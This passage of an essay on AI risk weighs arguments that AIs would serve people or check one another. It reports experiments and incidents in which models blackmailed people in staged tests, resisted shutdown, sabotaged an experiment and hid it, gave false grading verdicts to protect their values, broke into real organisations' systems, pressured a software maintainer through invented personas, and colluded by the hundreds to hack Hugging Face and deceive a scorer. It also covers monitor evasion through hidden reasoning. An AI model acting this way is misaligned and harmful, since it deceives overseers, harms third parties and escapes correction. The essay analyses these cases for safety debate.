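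Models from other companies behaved similarly. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent.

These rates are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the experimenters acknowledge this limitation of the story in their supplementary material. The story left the model no other way to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. A crash test is also deliberately violent, and a car that does badly in one is not especially likely to crash, but its owner would still want to know the result.

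Anthropic has since looked for the cause, and its *Teaching Claude why* describes two possible causes. The later stage of training, in which developers reward good answers, might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Or the behaviour might have come from the earlier stage, in which the network learns to predict text, and the later stage failed to remove it. Anthropic now mostly blames the earlier stage. Its safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, which did not prepare a model for work with tools. This fits a possibility Zador and LeCun left out, that a network could pick up self-preservation from human writing.

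The company then tried several ways of training the behaviour out. Training on examples in which a model turned down a similar chance to misbehave lowered the average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much data. Those conversations hardly resemble the tests, so the model is less likely to have memorised the right response.

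Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test. That is strong evidence that developers can correct such a fault once they find it. The result for Haiku 4.5 itself is weaker evidence, however. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic declined to give full results for these scenarios because the model often remarked that it was in a test, and the company did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models.

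### Resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, ran a simpler experiment in 2025 in which the models had nobody to threaten. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a list of mathematics problems, using a command to call up each new one. Partway through, each model received a notice that its next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

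A model might resist shutdown in order to finish its sums, just as Russell's robot would resist in order to fetch the coffee, so resistance need not mean that the model cares whether it survives. Thorstad finds the result unsurprising, since the researchers had told the models to finish the list and had given them no reason to think that a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when Palisade added that this applied even if the task was unfinished. It fell to 2 per cent only when the instructions said that the shutdown had priority over every other instruction.

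Researchers at Google DeepMind then ran further tests on three leading models. The models stopped resisting shutdown when the researchers told them how to shut themselves down, which was to carry on to the next problem. They also stopped resisting when told that the purpose was to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one, although a system that wanted to survive should have resisted more. According to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, the researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than self-preservation did.

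Palisade replies in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* that models will often face conflicting instructions in the real world. This is a fair point, because someone who has to stop a machine in a hurry may not word the order well, and an emergency stop on a factory floor works whatever the operator says. But none of these experiments gave a model a task in which carrying on would hurt anyone, and the strongest resistance came from one model out of thirteen. Thorstad therefore thinks the results fall far short of showing that future systems will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. The experiments suggest that the models of 2025 had no wish to live, and that an ordinary instruction would not reliably stop some of them.

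### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the British government. They compare research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) to an earlier scientific embarrassment.

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. By 1978 many researchers thought they would soon be able to talk to apes. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

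Summerfield and colleagues argue that much of the research on scheming relies on striking anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no agreed definition of scheming, and talks loosely about what models believe and want. One of their examples is the story that GPT-4 hired an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who retell the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model.

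They also offer a good comparison for the shutdown experiments. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. If the model wavers, nobody thinks humanity is in danger. A model told both to finish its sums and to shut down faces the same kind of conflict, and its wavering sounds sinister only because of the story around it. A model that blackmails someone in a scripted drama may similarly be like an actor playing a gangster, whose performance is no evidence of how he behaves at home.

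The comparison to an actor is weaker for an agent with tools, which can send a real threat to a real person even while playing a role. This doesn't undermine Summerfield and colleagues' main point, that a model's behavior in an invented drama is poor evidence of what it will do without one. They asked for proper counts and for comparisons in which only one thing changes, and some of the later work provides both. They did not claim that scheming was impossible or even unlikely in future models.

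### Newer models with objections of their own

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from six developers, usually running each scenario 20 times per model. They searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some, so they warn against using the failure rates to rank models. Even 20 runs without a failure can't rule out a true failure rate as high as 14 per cent.

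In one scenario, a model working as a research agent in an AI laboratory has objected to an experiment because it thinks the experiment will remove another model's ability to say it withdraws consent. The project leader has overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe in detail, Gemini made sure the experiment would have no effect, then reported success. It confessed only when the project leader asked direct questions. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 hid a change once. Ten other models never hid a change in a combined 200 runs, although several often overrode the project leader's decision openly, in up to 13 of 20 runs.

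In the most careful of these experiments, models read transcripts of other models and judged whether each had complied with its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts the AI had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress other AIs, so the right answer was always "non-compliant". The researchers changed one sentence, which described what would happen to the answers.

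| What the judge read about its answers | Wrong answers by Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" will be used to discourage such behaviour in future models | 85.6% |
| Nothing about the consequences | 27.8% |
| "Compliant" will be used to discourage such behaviour in future models | 16.7% |

Each figure comes from 90 attempts. Because the transcripts stayed the same, the sentence must account for most of the difference. Several other Claude models showed the same pattern. Models from other companies gave wrong answers much less often, but the transcripts concerned values that Claude models are especially likely to defend. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong answers to 6.7 per cent, mostly because the model then often refused to answer, which Anthropic's rules allow. Some Claude models gave the wrong answer even when they had an explicit option to decline.

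This result comes closer than the blackmail test to showing a machine with goals of its own. Nobody had asked the judges to protect refusals, but they gave false answers to stop developers from training a value out of later models, much as Omohundro's book-loving machine would protect its goal. The value is a decent one, and nothing here suggests a wish to rule. But Lynch and colleagues' result contradicts the service argument more directly than any threat in an invented email does, because developers need honest marking to change a model's values.

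Some models showed the opposite fault in another scenario, where a founder who is winding up his company has paid himself $35,000 and wants to hide it from his investors. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records to help him in all 20 runs, and Grok 4.3 did so in 19. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In some other runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's own laptop, although under OpenAI's published rules its models should only refuse in such a case. An AI cannot serve both a swindler and the people he is swindling, and the service argument does not specify which of them it should serve.

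### Six runs out of 141,006

Part of Summerfield and colleagues' complaint does not apply to real incidents, because nobody wrote a story to produce them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. The six runs affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

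In all six runs, a model had to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and that no model had pursued a goal of its own.

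The bad set-up explains how the models reached real computers. It explains less well what they did once there were signs that the computers were real, and the three models behaved differently at that point.

Four of the runs used Claude Opus 4.7. It got into a real company's database, which held several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

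Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early on, it reasoned that this would be wrong if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that the internet was not real, partly because it took a calendar date in 2026 as proof that the environment was staged. It also tried and failed to get money for a service it needed. It sought the money only to finish the exercise, which is a small example of what Bostrom meant by an instrumental goal.

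An unreleased research model also broke into a company's system, but stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

The first explanation for these cases is that people set the models up badly. The second, at least for Opus 4.7, is that the model carried on with its task when it had reason to stop. Anthropic says that Mythos 5's conduct fell short whatever it believed about its surroundings. Being told that a setting is simulated is a good excuse at first, but a much poorer one once there is clear evidence that the setting is real.

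Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That is rare, but a million similar runs would include about 43 at the same rate, and agents now do a great deal of work. The rate also depends on what one counts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that by September a far larger search had brought the number of incidents to four, all in tests built by the same outside firm. Dividing four by 481 million would give a much smaller rate, but it would mean very little because few of those transcripts can have offered a model a real target to attack.

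Other companies had similar trouble. *AI agents are going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that a Meta model also reached the internet through a mistake by Irregular and changed another company's internal systems. OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations its agents might have affected.

### The British institute's 122 runs

AISI, whose researchers had warned against reading too much into staged scenarios, had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents running on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

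| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its runs, or about a fifth. But those runs were not independent, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

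In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The institute also hadn't told it to leave real people alone, because it had thought that models with safety training wouldn't need that instruction. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible by permitted means. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

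In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", a fitting label because the genie in the stories grants a wish in a way that ruins the person who made it. The label also fits the evidence better than a desire for power does, because no agent tried to break out of the institute's sealed environment or attack its systems, as an agent trying to escape presumably would have.

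The institute's technical report, which Willison quotes, calls it uncertain how far the agent understood that the people were real. In October Anthropic published its own review. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the company found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and that it was dealing with real developers was not enough. The model may have taken these messages as part of the exercise too. Either way, the user has the same problem, because the agent carried on after being told the truth.

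This finding counts against the service argument's third premise, that people check the results and reject whatever misses the goal. People did check in this case, and a maintainer rejected the code, but AISI says that in several cases the checks succeeded only narrowly and depended on somebody being watchful. LeCun's reply to Russell, that people can correct a machine's objectives, also assumes that the machine responds to correction while it is working as well as afterwards, when engineers can retrain it.

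### Police tips and visa forms

The cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 were less serious. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for submitting information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, although it had seen nothing. DT Next's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* quotes it as writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The police system marked the tip as spam.

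Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Khaama Press' *Anthropic Reports AI Misbehavior on US Government Websites* lists other misconduct, including exploiting flaws in other organisations' software and getting round limits that Anthropic had placed on its own web tools. Anthropic said that the known cases had minimal effects, but the White House spoke of "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government systems.

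In the case of the false police tip, Haiku 4.5 followed a careless instruction without the common sense that would stop most office juniors. It would be silly to see this as a bid for power. Pinker thought that such common sense was part of intelligence, but Haiku 4.5 could surely have explained, if asked, why nobody should send the police invented evidence. It was also the first model in Anthropic's clean record on blackmail, so a perfect score on a test of one kind of misconduct evidently did not prevent another kind.

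Nearly all these incidents happened in tests or training, but Lynch and colleagues mention an agent that overstepped outside the laboratory. It ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an agent broad access to a user's tools. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a programming library, rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The attack was much milder than the blackmail in Anthropic's story, but it targeted a real person.

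### Whether newer models behave better

In Anthropic's July incidents, the only model that stopped by itself was the newest of the three. The company saw this as a hopeful pattern but cautioned that three cases prove little. In October it said that its newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to take destructive actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, reports that automated monitors searched recent internal tests and found no model breaking out of the company's own sandbox, although models had made use of sandboxes that staff had misconfigured. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rates the risk from misalignment as "low". In all these cases Anthropic is judging its own products, but it has also published much that reflects badly on it.

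In late September, OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press reports that its researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI had to weigh the model's much greater ability to complete tasks against its unauthorised behaviour.

The two companies' accounts are compatible if a model's behavior depends more on its training than on its ability. The blackmail results suggest that it does, because Anthropic's models became more capable while the blackmail stopped. If so, more capable models need not behave worse, and developers can train them to behave better. The service argument then holds for a given model to the extent that its developers have succeeded, and nobody can assume that it holds for every AI.

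However, developers can only train away faults they know about. Anthropic learned of its July incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, three months after the earliest one. Anthropic also admits that its checks cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. It adds that today's models are not capable enough for a fault like the tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic, which gives developers some time to improve the checks.

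## Whether many AIs would check one another

The many-AIs argument relies on the idea that somebody else's AI could expose a fault that a developer has missed. To restrain a dangerous AI, systems with other owners would have to detect what it was doing, be able to stop it, and act against it rather than ignore it or join in. A bank's fraud detector works roughly like this against a thief's AI, because the bank bought it to avoid losing money.

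### LeCun's defensive machine

In his 2019 debate with Russell, LeCun wrote that a machine designed solely to neutralise a rogue superintelligent one would win every time, given similar computing resources, because "specialized machines always beat general ones". He compared these defensive systems to police whose jurisdiction covers only AI.

Chess supports his view, since programs small enough to run on a phone have long beaten chatbots that need racks of chips. But the rules of chess never change, and a chess program is always given the board it has to analyze. Nobody who defends a company's computers has those advantages. Suppose an attacker and a defender each have 100 units of computing, and there are 100 places where an intruder might get in. If the defender puts one unit on each place, the attacker can use all 100 on the weakest. A good defender would put more units on the places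 most likely to be attacked, but would still have to guard many places.

It would also be hard to keep the defender specialised. A general-purpose AI could break into a computer, forge an invoice or talk an employee into opening a door. A machine that could counter all of these would have to understand computers, accounts and people, so it would be quite general itself.

LeCun's proposal looks better if the defender doesn't need to be more skilful than the attacker. A night watchman who can't pick a lock can still call the police when he sees someone picking one. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that GPT-4o could catch a stronger model cheating on programming tasks by reading that model's written reasoning. But when the researchers trained the stronger model extensively to avoid being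 flagged, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention.

In the 2019 debate, LeCun suggested that people could use a similarly powerful AI to set another AI's objectives, much as one network judges another's output in some kinds of training. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that optimising a system against a fixed judge does not work.

### Ten systems and one flaw

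Having many systems makes a check more reliable only if they don't all fail together. Suppose that ten systems watch one another, that each has a 0.1 chance of going wrong, and that the check works unless more than half go wrong at once. If the failures are independent, this happens about 0.015 per cent of the time, or once in 6,800. Nearly all of that is the chance of exactly six failures:

210 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.00014

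Here 210 is the number of ways to choose six systems out of ten. If all ten share one flaw, so that they only go wrong together, the chance is 10 per cent, nearly 700 times as high.

The table also includes an intermediate case, which assumes a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that affects all ten systems. Each system's total risk is still 0.1, and the rest of that risk is independent of the other systems.

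| How the systems fail | At least one goes wrong | More than half go wrong together |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 65% | 0.015% |
| With a 1% chance of a shared flaw | 62% | 1% |
| All together or not at all | 10% | 10% |

When systems are independent, one of them causes trouble more often, but the others can usually deal with it. A small chance of a shared flaw removes most of that protection. Adding more systems would not help much, because it lowers only the risk from independent failures, which is already tiny.

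*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, measured how similar the mistakes of more than 350 models were. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

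In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Models asked to grade others gave higher marks to those whose mistakes resembled their own. A likely reason for the similarity is that developers train models on much of the same text with similar methods.

However, a study of examination errors can't show how often dangerous behaviour would coincide, because a wrong answer in a test is not a plan to deceive anybody. Lynch and colleagues found that models from different companies differ in how they misbehave, so their failures are not identical, even though they aren't independent.

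### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents came across other agents breaking the rules, and most joined in. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known weaknesses in software. It had started tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

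METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. They found that many agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way. The test's designers had not intended this, but they estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in the test have this problem.

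On 8 July one agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a software store that all the agents used. Others found it and replied. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They had read the paper describing the test and believed that an automatic scorer would examine how they got each answer, so they spent days trying to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the answers would have passed without the deception.

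Their search for information about the scorer led them to Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that users of the site had left exposed online. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds dropped their other projects to help. About 700 took part. OpenAI says the agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

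METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing several motives for each. It found that 97 aimed to get access to the scorer or information about it, 89 aimed to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 aimed to help other agents. METR did not check the classifications in detail. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). In both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing mark, and neither account describes an attempt to gain power.

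Some agents deliberately ended or endangered their own runs so that others could learn how the scoring worked. When one hesitated, another pressed it to keep its commitment because the results could save hundreds.

A few agents did restrain themselves or one another. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the group whether it could email a real researcher for access to some data. A third agent vetoed this as manipulating a person, and the agent that had asked complied. The agent that objected appears to have been the same one that had found the exposed credentials.

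None of the agents alerted a human. METR searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report but did not look for one.

### How people found and stopped it

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Its agents had been leaving one another notes since May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier message board, but those on call advised against stopping the test, saying it was unnecessary. After the software store crashed on 4 July, OpenAI closed several gaps and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for such incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

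Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a language model that searches security data for what may be real threats. A large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its test. The next day the two companies compared their findings and realized that they were tracing the same stolen credentials. OpenAI stopped the test and, by 23 July, reported that it had shut down work with the family of models mainly responsible.

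### A limited test of rivalry

The attack disproves the idea that AIs automatically restrain one another, but the agents all belonged to OpenAI and were not rivals. About 95 per cent ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so most had identical training. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. The same cheat would have helped all the agents, and none worked for an owner who stood to lose from it.

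GPT-5.6 Sol's presence shows that cooperation could extend beyond copies of one model. On 19 July, agents running on yet another internal model found what the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the software store. But these models all came from OpenAI. A proper test would need agents from competing companies, with one company's agents able to expose or stop another's.

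Hugging Face's defence comes closer to such a test. Its detection software, which had a different owner from the attackers, found them. The company then used other AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

But Hugging Face had trouble finding an AI that would do this work. Safeguards on the leading commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because, as The Stack explains, the analysis meant submitting large amounts of real attack material. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, and ran it on its own computers. Kurzweil could fairly count this in his favour, since another developer's AI was available when the first ones refused. But safeguards had restricted the defenders more than the attacking agents, whose safeguards OpenAI had loosened.

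### AI as a supervisor

A developer can also set one AI to watch another without waiting for a rival to do it. OpenAI uses an automatic reviewer in its products but had not run it during the test. When OpenAI ran it on records of the agents' work after the attack, it found that the reviewer would have flagged many of their dangerous actions. This suggests that existing tools could have caught the attack early, although somebody would have had to act on the warning, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June.

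METR had to rely on AI for much of its own investigation because each record was extremely long. It used about $400,000 in computing credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the records. The model saved a lot of time but often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless test, and the reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second reviewer, which replied that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change.

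METR found no sign that its reviewers had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, so as a reviewer it was partly investigating its own copies. Goel and colleagues found that models favour others like themselves. In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude models gave false verdicts to protect the values of future models.

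Planning for collusion between a worker and its supervisor is therefore reasonable. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher in METR's investigation, had studied this problem with colleagues in *AI Control* (2023). They had GPT-4 write programs and try to slip hidden faults into them. In one arrangement, the weaker but more trustworthy GPT-3.5 checked the code and edited anything suspicious. In another, a second copy of GPT-4 checked the code, with precautions against collusion between the copies. Both worked substantially better than simple methods.

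Developers could test such a supervisor by planting programs with known faults among the real ones. This would expose a supervisor that lets everything through, unless it can tell which faults people already know about. Developers could also give every agent an easy way to report others to a human. OpenAI's agents might not have used one, but some had considered reporting and saw no way to do it.

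### Whom a balance would protect

Hugging Face's software protected people because it worked for a company that people run. If every capable AI worked for some person or group, a balance among AIs would be a balance among their owners. People who had such an AI would be better protected than people who didn't, but no machine would be in charge.

If AIs did not work for people, a balance among them would be much less reassuring. Equally powerful rivals may deter one another, as Bostrom allowed, but they can also avoid a fight by dividing up what belongs to someone weaker. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria each wanted to stop the others from growing too strong. They kept the balance by partitioning Poland in three stages, the last of which ended the Polish state in 1795.

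A small experiment suggests that AIs can reach such an arrangement without planning it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms. Without being told to collude, the models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, which benefited the firms and would have meant that customers paid more. The rival agents had opposing commercial interests, but both ran on GPT-4 in the main experiments, so this is also an imperfect test of AIs from different developers.

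The many-AIs argument can therefore allow for some misaligned systems, but it holds only if enough of the powerful ones work for people. The same is true of LeCun's police force. In the 2019 debate, Bengio took Russell's objection to be that defensive machines could also have misaligned aims, and would have weapons. People would need a way to control them. That may be feasible with a narrow detector like Hugging Face's, which can raise an alarm and leave the response to its owner, but it would be much harder with a machine powerful enough to defeat a superintelligence.

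## Whether an AI in control would have any use for human labour

Even if other AIs failed to stop an AI system from gaining power over people, it would have a use for forced labour only if the work produced more than the resources it used to keep the workers. Human masters faced the same trade-off, and economists have worked out when forcing people to work benefited them.

### When forced labour pays

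Evsey Domar, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a well-known explanation in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969, published in a journal in 1970). His starting point was Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 but serfs a century later, even though conquest had opened up vast new lands in between. Domar reasoned that where good land is plentiful, peasants can farm for themselves, so an employer has to pay them about as much as they could earn alone and keeps almost nothing. The tsars wanted a large class of landowners to fight their wars, and supported it by taking away the peasants' right to leave, so that landowners no longer had to compete for workers.

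An owner will prefer a captive to a free worker if the captive brings him more profit. Captives may work less well, and somebody has to feed and guard them, but they earn no wage. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Who does the work | Value of a day's work | Daily cost | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free worker when labour is scarce | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Captive | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Free worker when labour is plentiful | 100 | 35 | 65 |
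| Machine | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The first two rows describe Domar's Russia. In the third, population growth has pushed wages down until a free worker costs little more than a captive, so, in Domar's words, owning people "becomes pointless".

The historical evidence partly supports Domar. In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie studied 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757 and found that, on balance, scarcer labour meant more coercion. But the Black Death also made labour scarce in England, and serfdom did not return there. Domar admitted that he had no good economic explanation for this, and suggested that landowners also needed a government willing and able to help them. An AI that had already taken over would have that power, so the only doubt is whether it would have a reason to force people to work.

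Domar's comparison did not include the machine in the last row. An owner with only one machine, even a very good one, would still gain by keeping the captive as well. If the owner can get as many machines as there is work for, he would no longer gain by keeping the captive, because a machine could do the captive's share for 8, while the captive's keep costs 30.

Machines that do only part of a job can make human labour more valuable. Domar mentions Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which made American slavery much more profitable. The gin separated the fibre from the seeds, but people still had to pick the cotton. Similarly, an AI that could plan everything but had few robots might find human manual labour very valuable.

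### Muscles and hands

In the film *The Matrix*, machines use humans as batteries. Fix (2023) objects that people are not net producers of energy, so keeping them alive would waste energy.

People would also be a poor source of muscle power. A person uses roughly 100 watts of food energy, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Someone doing steady physical work can deliver about 75 watts for eight hours, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours, and has to eat more than usual to do it. An electric motor needs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of electricity for the same work. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs ten cents, less than a single meal for the worker.

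Few employers today pay for muscle power alone, however. They also pay for hands that can thread a cable or pick up an egg, and a robot's hour of such work is harder to price because so much depends on how long the robot lasts. Suppose a captive costs $10 a day to feed, house and guard, and works ten hours, so that each hour costs $1. A $30,000 robot that did equally good work for 20 hours a day over three years would cost about $1.43 an hour, including six cents for electricity. At half the price it would cost about 75 cents, less than the captive. But if it wore out after 1,000 hours, even the cheaper robot would cost $15 an hour. (These figures are invented too.)

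Today's robots are not close to this. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR debates the subject with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics for years. Cotra says manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but they are not very useful. She suspects their software holds them back more than their bodies do. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard, and a robot that has to go back to the factory every week will not pay for itself. He recalls some simple delivery robots that seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later they still hadn't, although their maker had grown a great deal.

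### What it takes to make a chip

An AI also needs chips and electricity, and making chips takes factories, materials and supply chains. How long it would need people to provide these depends partly on how fast AI improves. The novelist Ramez Naam argued against expecting a sudden leap to superintelligence, because the difficulty of building a machine grows faster than its intelligence. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, expected faster progress than Naam did, but thought the answer depended on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

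An essay in Nautilus raises the problem of supply chains in reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who imagined robot factories building more robot factories across the Nevada desert. Those factories would need materials, which other robots would have to mine and transport, and somebody would have to make those robots first. Greatly increasing the output of one advanced product requires increasing the output of everything that goes into it.

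Lee adds that much of the necessary knowledge is not in any textbook. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines behind. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

Cotra and Lee therefore disagree about when AI could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Both are forecasting something unprecedented, though Lee can point to several robots that took longer than people expected. But Cotra notes that robots may not be the only route. A superintelligent AI might direct people in laboratories to develop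 tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she finds it hard to say that this is very unlikely.

### Whether human work would keep its value

People might remain useful even if machines could do every job better. The economist Noah Smith argued this in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), using comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do what it is best at relative to the other things it could do.

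In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can provide an hour of medical care worth $1,000, while a human doctor's hour is worth $200. The same computing power could instead do electrical engineering worth $2,000. Using it for medicine would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human doctor. This reasoning holds as long as computing power is limited in a way that human labour isn't.

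The supply of AI labour is limited at present. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using leading models, far fewer than the number of human workers. The same memory could run billions of agents using efficient open models, so the scarcity of AI labour depends on how capable the agents need to be.

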